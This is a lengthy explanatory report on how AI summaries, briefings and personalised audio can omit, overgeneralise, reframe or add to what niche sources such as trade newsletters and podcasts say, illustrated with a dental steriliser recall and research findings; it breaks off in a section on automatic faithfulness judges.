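# How AI summaries and personalised formats can distort what readers learn from podcasts, social media and the trade press

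## How AI summaries reach readers of specialist sources

An AI summary is a short text or spoken passage that a language model produces from a longer source, so that people can learn what the source contains without reading or listening to all of it. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Its summaries now appear above search results, in chatbot answers, under email subject lines, on locked phone screens and in personalised morning briefings. A summary can drop a condition, change a claim, invent a detail or credit a statement to the wrong person. Researchers have documented both accurate and distorted summaries.

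Most of that research concerns mainstream news. But many people rely on niche sources for their work or hobby, such as podcasts, newsletters, forums, social media accounts and trade titles that serve a small or specialist audience. A niche source is often the only one reporting a matter, so someone who gets a bad summary may never see another report that would expose the mistake.

### Faithful and factually correct

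Suppose a weekly newsletter for dental practices reports that a manufacturer is recalling door seals for one model of steriliser. The recall covers only seals from production lot 15, which the manufacturer sold in Ireland and the Netherlands between March and May. Three practices have reported escaping steam, with no injuries. The manufacturer considers machines with other seals safe to use. A repair engineer interviewed by the editor suspects that the fault is in the glue and may affect other lots. No other outlet covers the recall.

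A summary of this item is faithful if the item supports everything in the summary, and factually correct if what the summary states is true. If the editor mistyped the lot number, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but factually wrong. A summary that gives the right number, because the model got it from somewhere else, is factually correct but unfaithful. A hallucination is content that neither the source nor the facts support, such as a sentence about two dental nurses with burns.

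Anyone who has the newsletter can check whether a summary is faithful to it, even without knowing much about sterilisers. Checking whether the summary is factually correct takes independent evidence, which a researcher may not be able to get when only one newsletter reports the matter.

Retrieval means searching for documents and passing them to the model before it writes. Without retrieval, the model can use only what it learned in training, which cannot include a product recall announced last week. Personalisation means changing which items a user sees, or how they are worded, based on data the system holds about that user.

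### The products in use in 2026

Search overviews probably reach the most people and require the least effort from them. Google's AI Overviews place a few generated paragraphs above the ordinary links. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, Google had brought them to every country in the institute's survey except France by March 2026. Google switches them off for some news queries, chiefly those about breaking events, but leaves them on for background questions. A dentist's question about steriliser seals would most likely count as background. Google also offers AI Mode, which answers a search as a chatbot would. It passed a billion monthly users within a year of its debut, the online marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) reported in May, when Google announced agents that keep searching in the background.

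Chatbots answer typed or spoken questions, usually after retrieving relevant material, and let the user ask follow-up questions. Their audience is similarly large: Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported Alphabet's figure of more than 1 billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app. That figure covers every use of the app, so it is weak evidence of how many people use it to follow a specialist subject.

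A browser's summary button works on the page the reader already has open, so the system doesn't need to search for it. Chatbot companies now offer add-ons that do something similar. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that its ChatGPT add-on was extended to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi in August 2026. A user can give the model the contents of an open tab by mentioning that tab.

Notification and inbox summaries are the shortest. Apple presents them as a way to scan for key details. On an iPhone, they reduce a stack of notifications from one app to a single line, and in the Mail app they put a short summary beneath a message's subject line, according to the tips site TapSmart. Apple switched off notification summaries for news apps in January 2025 after several botched ones spread online. They returned as an option, with a warning in red that 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables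 Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reproduces: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The finished iOS 26 kept the option, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. The warning appears on the set-up screen for news and entertainment apps, but trade newsletters usually come by email, where summaries have a separate setting.

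Daily briefings have changed most over the past year. In September 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which gave subscribers paying $200 a month five to ten illustrated cards each day, according to The Star's *ChatGPT feature offers users a personalised daily briefing*. It chose topics using stored memories of the user, thumbs up or down on earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps and current news, and included subjects related to those the user had already explored. OpenAI aimed to balance familiar topics with new ones, according to its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*. OpenAI has since withdrawn Pulse. On 17 June 2026 it gave remaining users 14 days' notice and moved the function into scheduled tasks, which anyone can set up by asking for, say, a briefing every morning. Free users have been able to run up to three such tasks since August. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a daily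 brief and a watch on industry trends as examples, and a reviewer for Android Authority began with a morning news briefing meant to replace scrolling.

A task can also monitor a subject and send a message only when there is something worth reporting. This is convenient, but a reader who gets no message cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or the system missed a recall.

Google says its equivalent, Daily Brief, summarises material from Gmail, Google Calendar and the user's earlier chats. It deals mostly with appointments and errands, but it can also draw on newsletters in the inbox. Google began making it available to non-paying users in the United States in September 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026). Unlike search and chat, all these briefings arrive without the user asking a question. Pachal (2025), in *AI is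 becoming your morning briefing, and the media should worry*, called Pulse a possible turning point for that reason.

AI summaries also reach people as personalised audio. The Washington Post introduced "Your Personal Podcast" in December 2025. It picks stories based on a listener's reading history on the Post's own site, according to WBHM's *Is The Washington Post’s new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?*. Listeners can also set the topics, synthetic hosts and length, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. In May 2026 the interview podcast Me, Myself, and AI still presented it as an experiment in *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*. Google's voice assistant can read the Daily Brief aloud, according to Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. AI tools also turn audio into text. Since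 October 2026 paying ChatGPT users have been able to upload a recording and get back a transcript or a summary, though OpenAI cautions that transcripts may contain errors.

### From the newsletter to the reader

The steriliser recall passes through up to seven stages on its way into one of these products.

An AI system has to find a specialist source before summarising it. When a practice manager asks a chatbot about steriliser recalls, the chatbot turns the question into a search and retrieves a handful of pages. If a trade newsletter reporting the latest recall is behind a paywall or ranks low in the results, the model may receive a page about an older recall and summarise that instead.

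Software then converts the item to plain text, because the model works on text. It strips out page layout and extracts the text from PDFs. For podcasts, it transcribes the speech and identifies who is talking, which is called speaker labelling. This conversion can lose a lot number that the newsletter printed inside a picture, or turn a spoken "lot fifteen" into "lot fifty".

Next, the model shortens the item from four hundred words to forty, or to nine for a phone screen, by leaving most of it out. This risks omission, the loss of something a reader needs to understand the source correctly, such as the fact that a recall covers only a single lot.

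Older summarising software mostly copied whole sentences that it scored as important. Language models write new sentences, which read better but can more easily change the meaning. For example, "Seals from one lot sold in two countries" can become "steriliser seals in Europe". This is an overgeneralisation, a limited claim stated as if it applied more widely.

The summary may also attribute statements to people and claims to sources, and it can get these attributions wrong. It can turn the repair engineer's suspicion about the glue into an admission by the manufacturer, or link the whole item to a page that doesn't mention it.

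Some products then tailor the result to each user. If a user has only asked about implants, the briefing might put the recall last, or leave it out because it didn't match anything in their history.

Finally, someone reads the summary, often in a few seconds between other tasks. A reader who assumes the summary is complete may shut down a safe machine or keep using a faulty one.

Few products include all seven stages. The browser button skips the search, and a notification line may involve no tailoring. Errors from an early stage carry into later ones. If the lot number disappeared when software converted the page, the model cannot restore it, and its summary can match the text it received while misrepresenting what the newsletter printed. A test that gives a model clean text and grades the output therefore covers only the middle stages. Readers can usually open the full item through a link,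 but only a minority do.

### How many people read this way

Chatbots are still a minor but growing route to news. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of its respondents worldwide used them for news every week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. Across 45 markets, 34% of people who use chatbots for news ask for summaries, 30% want news made easier to understand and 42% ask follow-up questions. The 34% who ask for summaries are roughly three or four in every hundred people surveyed. Summarising is the most common use in Britain and Canada.

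AI summaries reach more people than that. The survey question covered only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it missed overviews in search results and summaries of notifications. It was also limited to news, and a dental nurse who asks a chatbot whether a seal is safe may not think of that as news.

The survey has no separate figures for niche sources. One indirect sign is that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day. If this pattern carries over from general news to professional and hobby reading, subscribers to trade newsletters and listeners to specialist podcasts would be among the heavier users of summaries. This is only a guess based on general news consumers.

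### Why niche sources may be more exposed

AI summaries are probably less reliable for niche sources than for front-page news. Models are likely to make more mistakes with niche material, and a larger share of those mistakes is likely to go uncorrected.

AI summaries may misrepresent specialist sources more often partly because trade writers use ordinary words in narrow senses. A "recall", for example, may mean that customers must send a product back or only that a technician will come and adjust it, and a model that has seen the common meaning far more often may default to it. Much niche material is also speech, and transcription introduces errors before any summarising begins. Forum members and podcast hosts also talk to regulars who know the running jokes, last month's dispute and which contributor sells the product under discussion, but little of this context is in the text that the model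 receives.

Errors are more likely to survive in summaries of specialist sources. When a summary garbles a story that fifty outlets have covered, retrieval can supply other accounts, and the reader will probably run into one. There is only one account of the steriliser recall. People also often turn to a summary of a specialist source because they are not specialists themselves, so they are less likely to notice that "lot 50" makes no sense.

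Both claims are open to challenge. A model summarising fifty reports can mix up details from different days, but a model summarising a single source has no other reports to confuse it with. Trade reporters often write plain, orderly prose with the essential facts at the top, which is easy to shorten. Current models also handle technical vocabulary better than most lay readers do. As for detection, many readers in a niche audience are experts, who may catch an error that the general public would miss in a political story.

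Much of this could be tested. If the argument about frequency is right, the same model should make more errors on podcasts, forum threads and trade reports than on mainstream articles of similar length. The argument about survival predicts that readers will correct fewer of the errors they meet, so testing it requires measuring corrections as well as error rates. Until someone measures both on niche material, results from mainstream news are only indirect evidence about trade newsletters.

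### What readers gain

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so to get more depth or explanation, 39% because they find AI faster than other ways of getting news, 36% to summarise complicated stories and 33% to translate news into the language they prefer.

Each of these benefits is arguably greater for niche sources. A specialist podcast may run for two hours and have only ten minutes that matter to a given listener. A trade report uses terms that a newcomer doesn't know, and a model can explain them. Translation matters too, because the dental newsletter comes out in only one language, whereas large news stories appear in many. A technician in Rotterdam who reads little English could learn of the recall from a Dutch summary and then ask which lot it concerns.

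How good a summary has to be depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. Suppose a specialist newsletter carries a product recall notice, along with an engineer's theory about the glue. Someone who would have read the newsletter carefully loses something by reading even a decent summary instead. But most people who might need the notice do not subscribe, and many subscribers do not open the newsletter. They would otherwise have heard nothing, so a summary that gets the product and lot number right leaves them better off, even if it omits the engineer's theory.

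## What summaries leave out

Every summary leaves out most of its source, but a missing detail counts as an omission only if the reader needs it. Omissions are harder to notice than other errors because every sentence in a summary can be faithful to the source while the whole misleads, and nothing on the page shows what is missing. A reader who doubts a story about dental nurses with burns can look for them in the newsletter, but won't know to look for a condition they have never heard of.

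### Measuring coverage

To measure faithfulness, a checker takes each statement in the summary and looks for support in the source. To find out what is missing, the checker has to start from the source instead. The usual measure is coverage:

*coverage = important points the summary keeps ÷ important points in the source*

Suppose a practice manager reads the steriliser recall and marks five points as important:

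1. A manufacturer is recalling door seals for one model of steriliser.
2. Three practices have reported escaping steam, with no injuries.
3. The recall covers only lot 15, sold in Ireland and the Netherlands between March and May.
4. The manufacturer considers machines with other seals safe to use.
5. A repair engineer suspects faulty glue that may affect other lots.

A model then generates this summary: "A manufacturer is recalling door seals for one model of steriliser. Three practices have reported escaping steam, but no one was hurt." The newsletter supports both sentences, so the summary scores 100% on faithfulness. It includes only two of the five points, so its coverage is 40%. A practice cannot tell from the summary whether its own seals are affected.

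The coverage score depends on who lists the important points. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade how much various details of medical consultations mattered. Their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders using a written rubric reached 0.66. A coverage figure means little unless its publisher explains how it chose the important points. The simple formula also gives every point the same weight, so omitting the lot number lowers the score no more than omitting the number of practices.

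### Why checks miss omissions

Companies that sell summarising software often check its output with a second language model, called a judge, which compares the summary with the source. Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. A judge passed if it scored the flawed note below the version without the error, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge designs, judges passed on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but on only 50% to 63% of those with omissions.

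They attribute this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the software listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two methods that worked this way flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a way to detect omissions by editing the source. The method changes one fact in a meeting transcript, such as "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much the edit lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method identified the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64%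 for the best method that only compared texts. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also moved the probabilities, and correcting for this cut the result to about 60%. Someone also has to name the fact to test for, which a reader who has not seen the source cannot do.

Omission is common where researchers have looked for it. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) also describes omission as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. These percentages can't be applied to newsletters or podcasts, because a clinical note is supposed to record nearly everything that matters and a news digest is not. But omissions are probably hard to detect there too, since the difficulty comes from text being missing, not from anything medical.

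### The length limit

The most obvious reason summaries leave things out is lack of space. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which questions each summary could still answer. One set of documents was abstracts of medical trials, which averaged 290 words. At 200 words, about a third shorter than the average abstract, GPT-4o's summaries still supported 81% of the content of the answers, and those of a Llama 3.1 model 71%. Summaries of 10 words usually kept the topic and the patients' condition, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

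In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) turned this trade-off into a general test. They borrowed the idea from information theory, where a rate-distortion curve shows how much a compressed signal must lose at each size. In their test, the rate is the summary's length, and the distortion is one minus the accuracy of answers based on the summary alone. A summary that allows 70 correct answers out of 100 has a distortion of 0.3.

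The test used English passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.2 broke each passage into points, arranged them from general to detailed and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The model under test then summarised the passage at increasing lengths. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions using only the summary, and the researchers plotted distortion against summary length.

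They also defined an ideal curve to compare with the real ones. An ideal summary includes the shortest points first, because that answers a given number of questions in the fewest words. The five points of the steriliser recall, as worded above, take 11, 9, 16, 10 and 11 words, so an ideal summary could answer three of the five questions in 30 words, for a distortion of 0.4, and all five in 57. The lot number would come last because that point is the longest. Gong and colleagues partly allow for differences in importance by plotting general and detailed questions separately, but within each level they count all questions equally.

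The distortion curves generally fell more steeply for larger models, which made better use of extra words. Below roughly 300 words, the small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as the large ones, but above roughly 500 words, further length barely reduced their distortion. Some curves, including GPT-4.1-mini's, rose in places, so that a longer summary led to fewer correct answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or hallucinations in the longer text may have led the model answering the questions to make mistakes. Small models also tended to miss the target length when asked for long summaries.

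The researchers published example curves rather than a full set of scores, so the 300-word and 500-word marks are approximate. Language models also wrote and answered the questions, and a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. The researchers did not test niche sources. If the pattern holds for them, a better model would barely improve a one-line notification about a trade report but could noticeably improve a two-page digest of a specialist podcast.

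### What models treat as important

A model writing a short summary has to favour some points over others, and its choices often differ from those of the people who need the information. Trienes and colleagues inferred each model's priorities from what its summaries included. They then asked 18 experts (physicians, astrophysicists, language-technology researchers and people who rated meeting transcripts) how important it was for a summary to answer each question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement between models and experts averaged 0.24, and the best model reached 0.35. A baseline that picked sentences at random scored 0.22.

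On a five-point scale, physicians gave the highest possible rating to the question of which significant statistical results a trial reported, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the models gave a lot of space to the broader context of the research, which the experts rated low. One expert's reason was that specialists could fill in the context themselves. This is awkward for a niche audience, since the summary uses its space on what regular readers already know.

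Experts also disagree with one another. Their ratings matched fairly well for meetings (0.60) and medical trials (0.46), but poorly for related-work sections of language-technology papers (0.26) and discussion sections in astrophysics (0.16). No model could match all the raters in those last two fields, but models also matched people weakly in the fields where people mostly agreed. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cautions that Trienes and colleagues did not control for a point's position in the document or its length, either of which can shift such estimates substantially.

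The models' ratings of what was important matched their own summaries only weakly, at 0.33 on average, so asking a model for such ratings does not reliably show what its summary will include. A user who wants the lot number is better off asking for it than relying on the model to include "the key details".

### Position in the text

A summary may also leave out a point because of where it appears in the source. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models used information best when it came at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it came in the middle. According to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), many models ignore material from the middle of a source when they summarise.

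However, the measured effect can be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with each third of their sources. Average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end. Only 4% to 8% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by 5% or more.

A summary would leave out little of importance from a trade report, which puts its main facts at the top. It is more likely to miss something important in a podcast, where a guest may make a claim in the first ten minutes and take part of it back after an hour.

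### Dropped qualifiers

Qualifiers are easy to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them. But shortening "Seals from lot 15 can leak" to "seals can leak" extends the claim to every seal.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how much context summaries leave out of the quarterly filings of large American companies. They split each filing into single facts and sorted these into headline results, context and routine text. Context, which included caveats, comparisons and offsetting factors, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in summaries that a model wrote in one pass. This loss contributed to changes in the investment decisions that other models made from the text. Summaries of calls with investors lost less context, probably because the transcripts were shorter and more of their content fitted into the same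 space.

Company filings are specialist documents, but they are not niche sources like a small newsletter or forum. Trade reports contain the same kinds of qualifier as filings, such as a lot number, a region or a date. Models are unlikely to treat these qualifiers more carefully in trade reports, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

### Overgeneralised science summaries

A summary that drops a qualifier often overgeneralises. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralisations in 4,900 summaries by 10 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

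A summary can broaden a conclusion by turning a finding about particular patients into a statement about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

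Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained at least one broad conclusion. The table shows how far the models' summaries exceeded that share, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

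Asking for accuracy produced worse summaries from every model in the table except Claude. Across the models tested, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one such instruction, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so the result doesn't show that every request for care will backfire. An instruction to keep doses, dates and group sizes might work better. Lowering the setting that controls randomness in the model's output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but users of ordinary chat apps usually can't change it.

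The comparison with human writers used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which physicians summarise new research for other physicians. Its summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the physicians' summaries. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so this does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the physicians' summaries had a broad conclusion, the models' share would be about 68%.

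Some of the counted changes are mild. One trial found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many careful science writers would make the same change. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements can be justified. They counted departures from the source without judging whether the evidence supported each broad statement, so their rates do not measure how often the summaries made false statements.

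There seems to be no direct replication on the models of 2026. The closest evidence is a follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), in which newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated broad scientific statements more favourably than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5's answers also favoured using such statements to report research, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests that the tendency may have persisted, but the survey did not measure summaries. The earlier finding that newer models did worse came from models released by early 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

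### Framing through emphasis

What a summary leaves out also affects how the rest sounds. Framing means presenting a matter so that one interpretation stands out, for instance through the choice of facts or a word such as "scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. In one example, the human summary reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's version left out the study and the species, which were the reason for the story, and described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals".

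Three language models voted on whether each summary framed its article or was neutral. Experts then labelled 320 of the summaries and found framing in 78% of those the models had classed as framed and 16% of those classed as neutral. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals. After correction, larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often had higher framing rates than human writers. In political news, nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate of about 53%, and in health and science many exceeded the human rate of 31%. Small, older models often had lower rates than human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle.

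The correction is based on model-written summaries, so it may fit the human baseline less well. Most of the systems are also several generations old, and a single sentence has to leave out more than a paragraph would. The result applies most directly to headline-length text such as notification lines, and it comes from mainstream news.

Omissions can also remove the source's framing. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) reports that experts objected to news summaries that weakened an article's moral point by leaving out quotations or examples. One summary didn't mention that a former president rarely criticises anyone in public, which made the criticism sound less serious. Opinion newsletters and specialist podcasts probably contain more framing that a summary could remove than plain news items do, and summaries of online discussions may leave out minority opinions.

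### Human summaries omit too

People leave things out as well, so comparing AI summaries with a perfect record holds them to a standard that people do not meet either. A headline writer has perhaps ten words, and an editor in a hurry may never reach a detail that comes late in the source. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with transcripts of the consultations, every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. In one collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Fox and colleagues point out that a concise note may properly leave out some of what a patient said, so not all of these omissions were mistakes.

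*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Ten headache specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, based on the medical literature. Systems built on Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions after retrieving abstracts from a medical database. Each specialist then graded the answers to five of the other questions, without knowing who or what had written them. This gave 50 gradings for each system and 50 for the specialists as a group. Graders started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw, such as a missing concept or reference.

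| Author of the answer | Completeness | Correctness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8.86 | 9.14 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 8.40 | 9.12 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.86 | 8.56 | 6.12 |

The specialists' answers were significantly more complete than those from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but not significantly more complete than Sonnet's. If Sonnet's answers were really just as complete, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The study had only ten questions, so there could still be a real difference. The graders preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it in 32. They valued details such as medication doses, as well as clinical judgment, which a model reading only abstracts may be unable to supply.

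Headache medicine is a narrow field, so the study is closer to specialist reading than most studies are. But it tested answers drawn from many papers rather than summaries of a single source, and newer models were already available when it was published.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included long books, research papers, several kinds of news and European Union law. Readers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, even though they were shorter, but rated GPT and Claude higher on coherence. A smooth summary can therefore seem more complete than it is.

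AI summaries may also vary less than human ones in what they omit. Editors at different outlets leave out different things, but Trienes and colleagues found that models from different companies prioritised broadly similar information. A reader who asks a second chatbot may therefore find the same information missing. This isn't certain, because Lee and colleagues found that different models kept different evidence from the same company filing.

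### Guaranteeing a level of coverage

A method called conformal summarisation aims to control omissions in advance. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, developed it for summaries that consist of sentences copied from the source. A user chooses a target, such as keeping at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. The procedure then runs as follows:

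1. People mark the important sentences in a set of sample documents, say 100.
2. A model gives every sentence in these documents an importance score.
3. For each document, the software finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep 80% of the marked sentences.
4. It sorts the 100 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 20th.
5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above this cut-off.

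The guarantee follows from counting. The new document has its own unknown cut-off. If the document is of the same kind as the 100 samples, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions before, between and after theirs. The summary misses its target only if that cut-off falls below the 20th lowest known one, which covers 20 of the 101 positions, so it succeeds with a probability of 81/101, or just over 80%. This holds even with a poor scoring model, but the summaries are then longer because the cut-off has to be lower to catch everything.

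In tests on earnings calls, news, scientific papers and two kinds of conversation, the conformal method reached its targets about as often as the theory predicts. But when Kuwahara and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini, with ten examples, to keep a stated share of the important content of earnings calls, it did so in only 55% to 70% of summaries, below the conformal target of 80%.

However, these summaries are long. At the 80% setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring the sentences, the method removed only 37% of the sentences from earnings calls and 26% from news articles. About 10% of the sentences in each set were important, so most of the sentences it kept were unimportant. Kuwahara and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the selected sentences more briefly. The results were about as short as ordinary AI summaries and kept much more of the important content, but the guarantee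 doesn't cover the rewritten versions.

The guarantee also applies only to documents on average, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular summary is among the one in five that may miss the target. Even a summary that meets the target can omit the most important point. A summary of the steriliser recall could keep four of the five important points, meet the 80% target and still leave out the lot number. The method also assumes that new documents resemble the samples, so a cut-off set on newspaper articles carries no guarantee for forum threads. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) extends the approach to other tasks that involve selecting content, but its guarantee also covers only the content that someone has defined as relevant.

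For a niche source, the main obstacle is getting a labelled sample. Kuwahara and colleagues found that 50 documents worked about as well as 100, so the publisher of the dental newsletter could label 50 of its own articles and offer readers summaries with a known level of coverage. A general chatbot that finds the newsletter through a search has no such sample.

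## What summaries add or reword

A summary can also contain information that its source does not. Suppose a summary of the steriliser recall opens with "Dental practices use pressurised steam to sterilise their instruments." This is true and may be useful to a newcomer, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't appear in the newsletter, whose subscribers already know it.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, mostly specialists, check 660 AI summaries by hand and separate unwanted additions from benign ones, which a reader would accept or welcome. Many researchers count every unsupported statement as a hallucination, even a true one, as *HALoGEN* (2025) does for summaries. A published hallucination rate may therefore include harmless background information.

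Even a true addition can mislead. If the model adds that the same manufacturer recalled a heating element three years ago, readers may assume the editor saw a pattern.

### How unsupported content gets in

A detail in a summary can come from the source or from the model's training, and the output doesn't show which. Small models may be more prone to adding outside material. *HALoGEN* includes a manual check of unsupported statements, in which one small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 that came from outside the source. But larger models add background too. Bao and colleagues tested models on deliberately difficult cases, and a benign addition was the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

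A model's knowledge from training also goes out of date, as *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) points out. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini are terrible at summarizing news* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after both had left. A model could similarly call a steriliser manufacturer by its old name after the company has changed it.

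*Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some studies in which models relied too much on memory when the supplied text contradicted it, and others in which they followed the text. In one study, models readily accepted a document that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence, but favoured their memory when another document supported that memory. If this holds generally, a browser's summary button, which summarises only the open newsletter, should be safer than a chatbot that retrieves the new recall together with an old one.

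Models can also add unsupported content without drawing on outside knowledge. Loose paraphrase can turn "three practices have reported escaping steam" into "steam hit staff at three practices", although the newsletter contains no mention of anyone near the machines. A model can also merge facts that are separate in the source. The manufacturer announced the recall and a repair engineer suspects the glue, but "the manufacturer and a repair engineer suspect the glue" attributes the engineer's opinion to both. The synthetic hosts of AI-made podcasts can add material in the same ways.

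Unsupported content tends to appear towards the end of long summaries, according to *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025). That study used small models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

Researchers usually measure faithfulness in four steps:

1. Split the summary into single statements, often sentences.
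2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the manufacturer".
3. Compare each statement with the source. Mark it as supported if the source backs all of it, contradicted if the source conflicts with any part of it, and unverifiable if the source neither confirms nor rules out some part of it.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

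A summary of a newsletter might read, "A manufacturer is recalling steriliser seals from lot 15, which it sold in Ireland and Belgium. Dental practices use pressurised steam to sterilise their instruments. There were no injuries." The first sentence contradicts the newsletter, which lists Ireland and the Netherlands. The second can't be verified from the newsletter and the third is supported, so one of three sentences passes and the summary scores 33%. If the checker splits the first sentence into one statement about the lot number and another about the countries, two of four statements pass and the score rises to 50%. Published percentages are therefore comparable only if the researchers split the summaries in the same way.

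Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people don't always apply that rule. The researchers used five language models to check each sentence in summaries that human checkers had marked as faithful. In one collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 14% of these summaries. The researchers then reviewed a sample of 27 such sentences and agreed that 24 were unfaithful. Many people seem to pass a summary when most of it is right.

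### How far automatic judges agree with people

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often use software instead. *Faithful by Design* (2026), for example, used a small model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trial records sentence by sentence.

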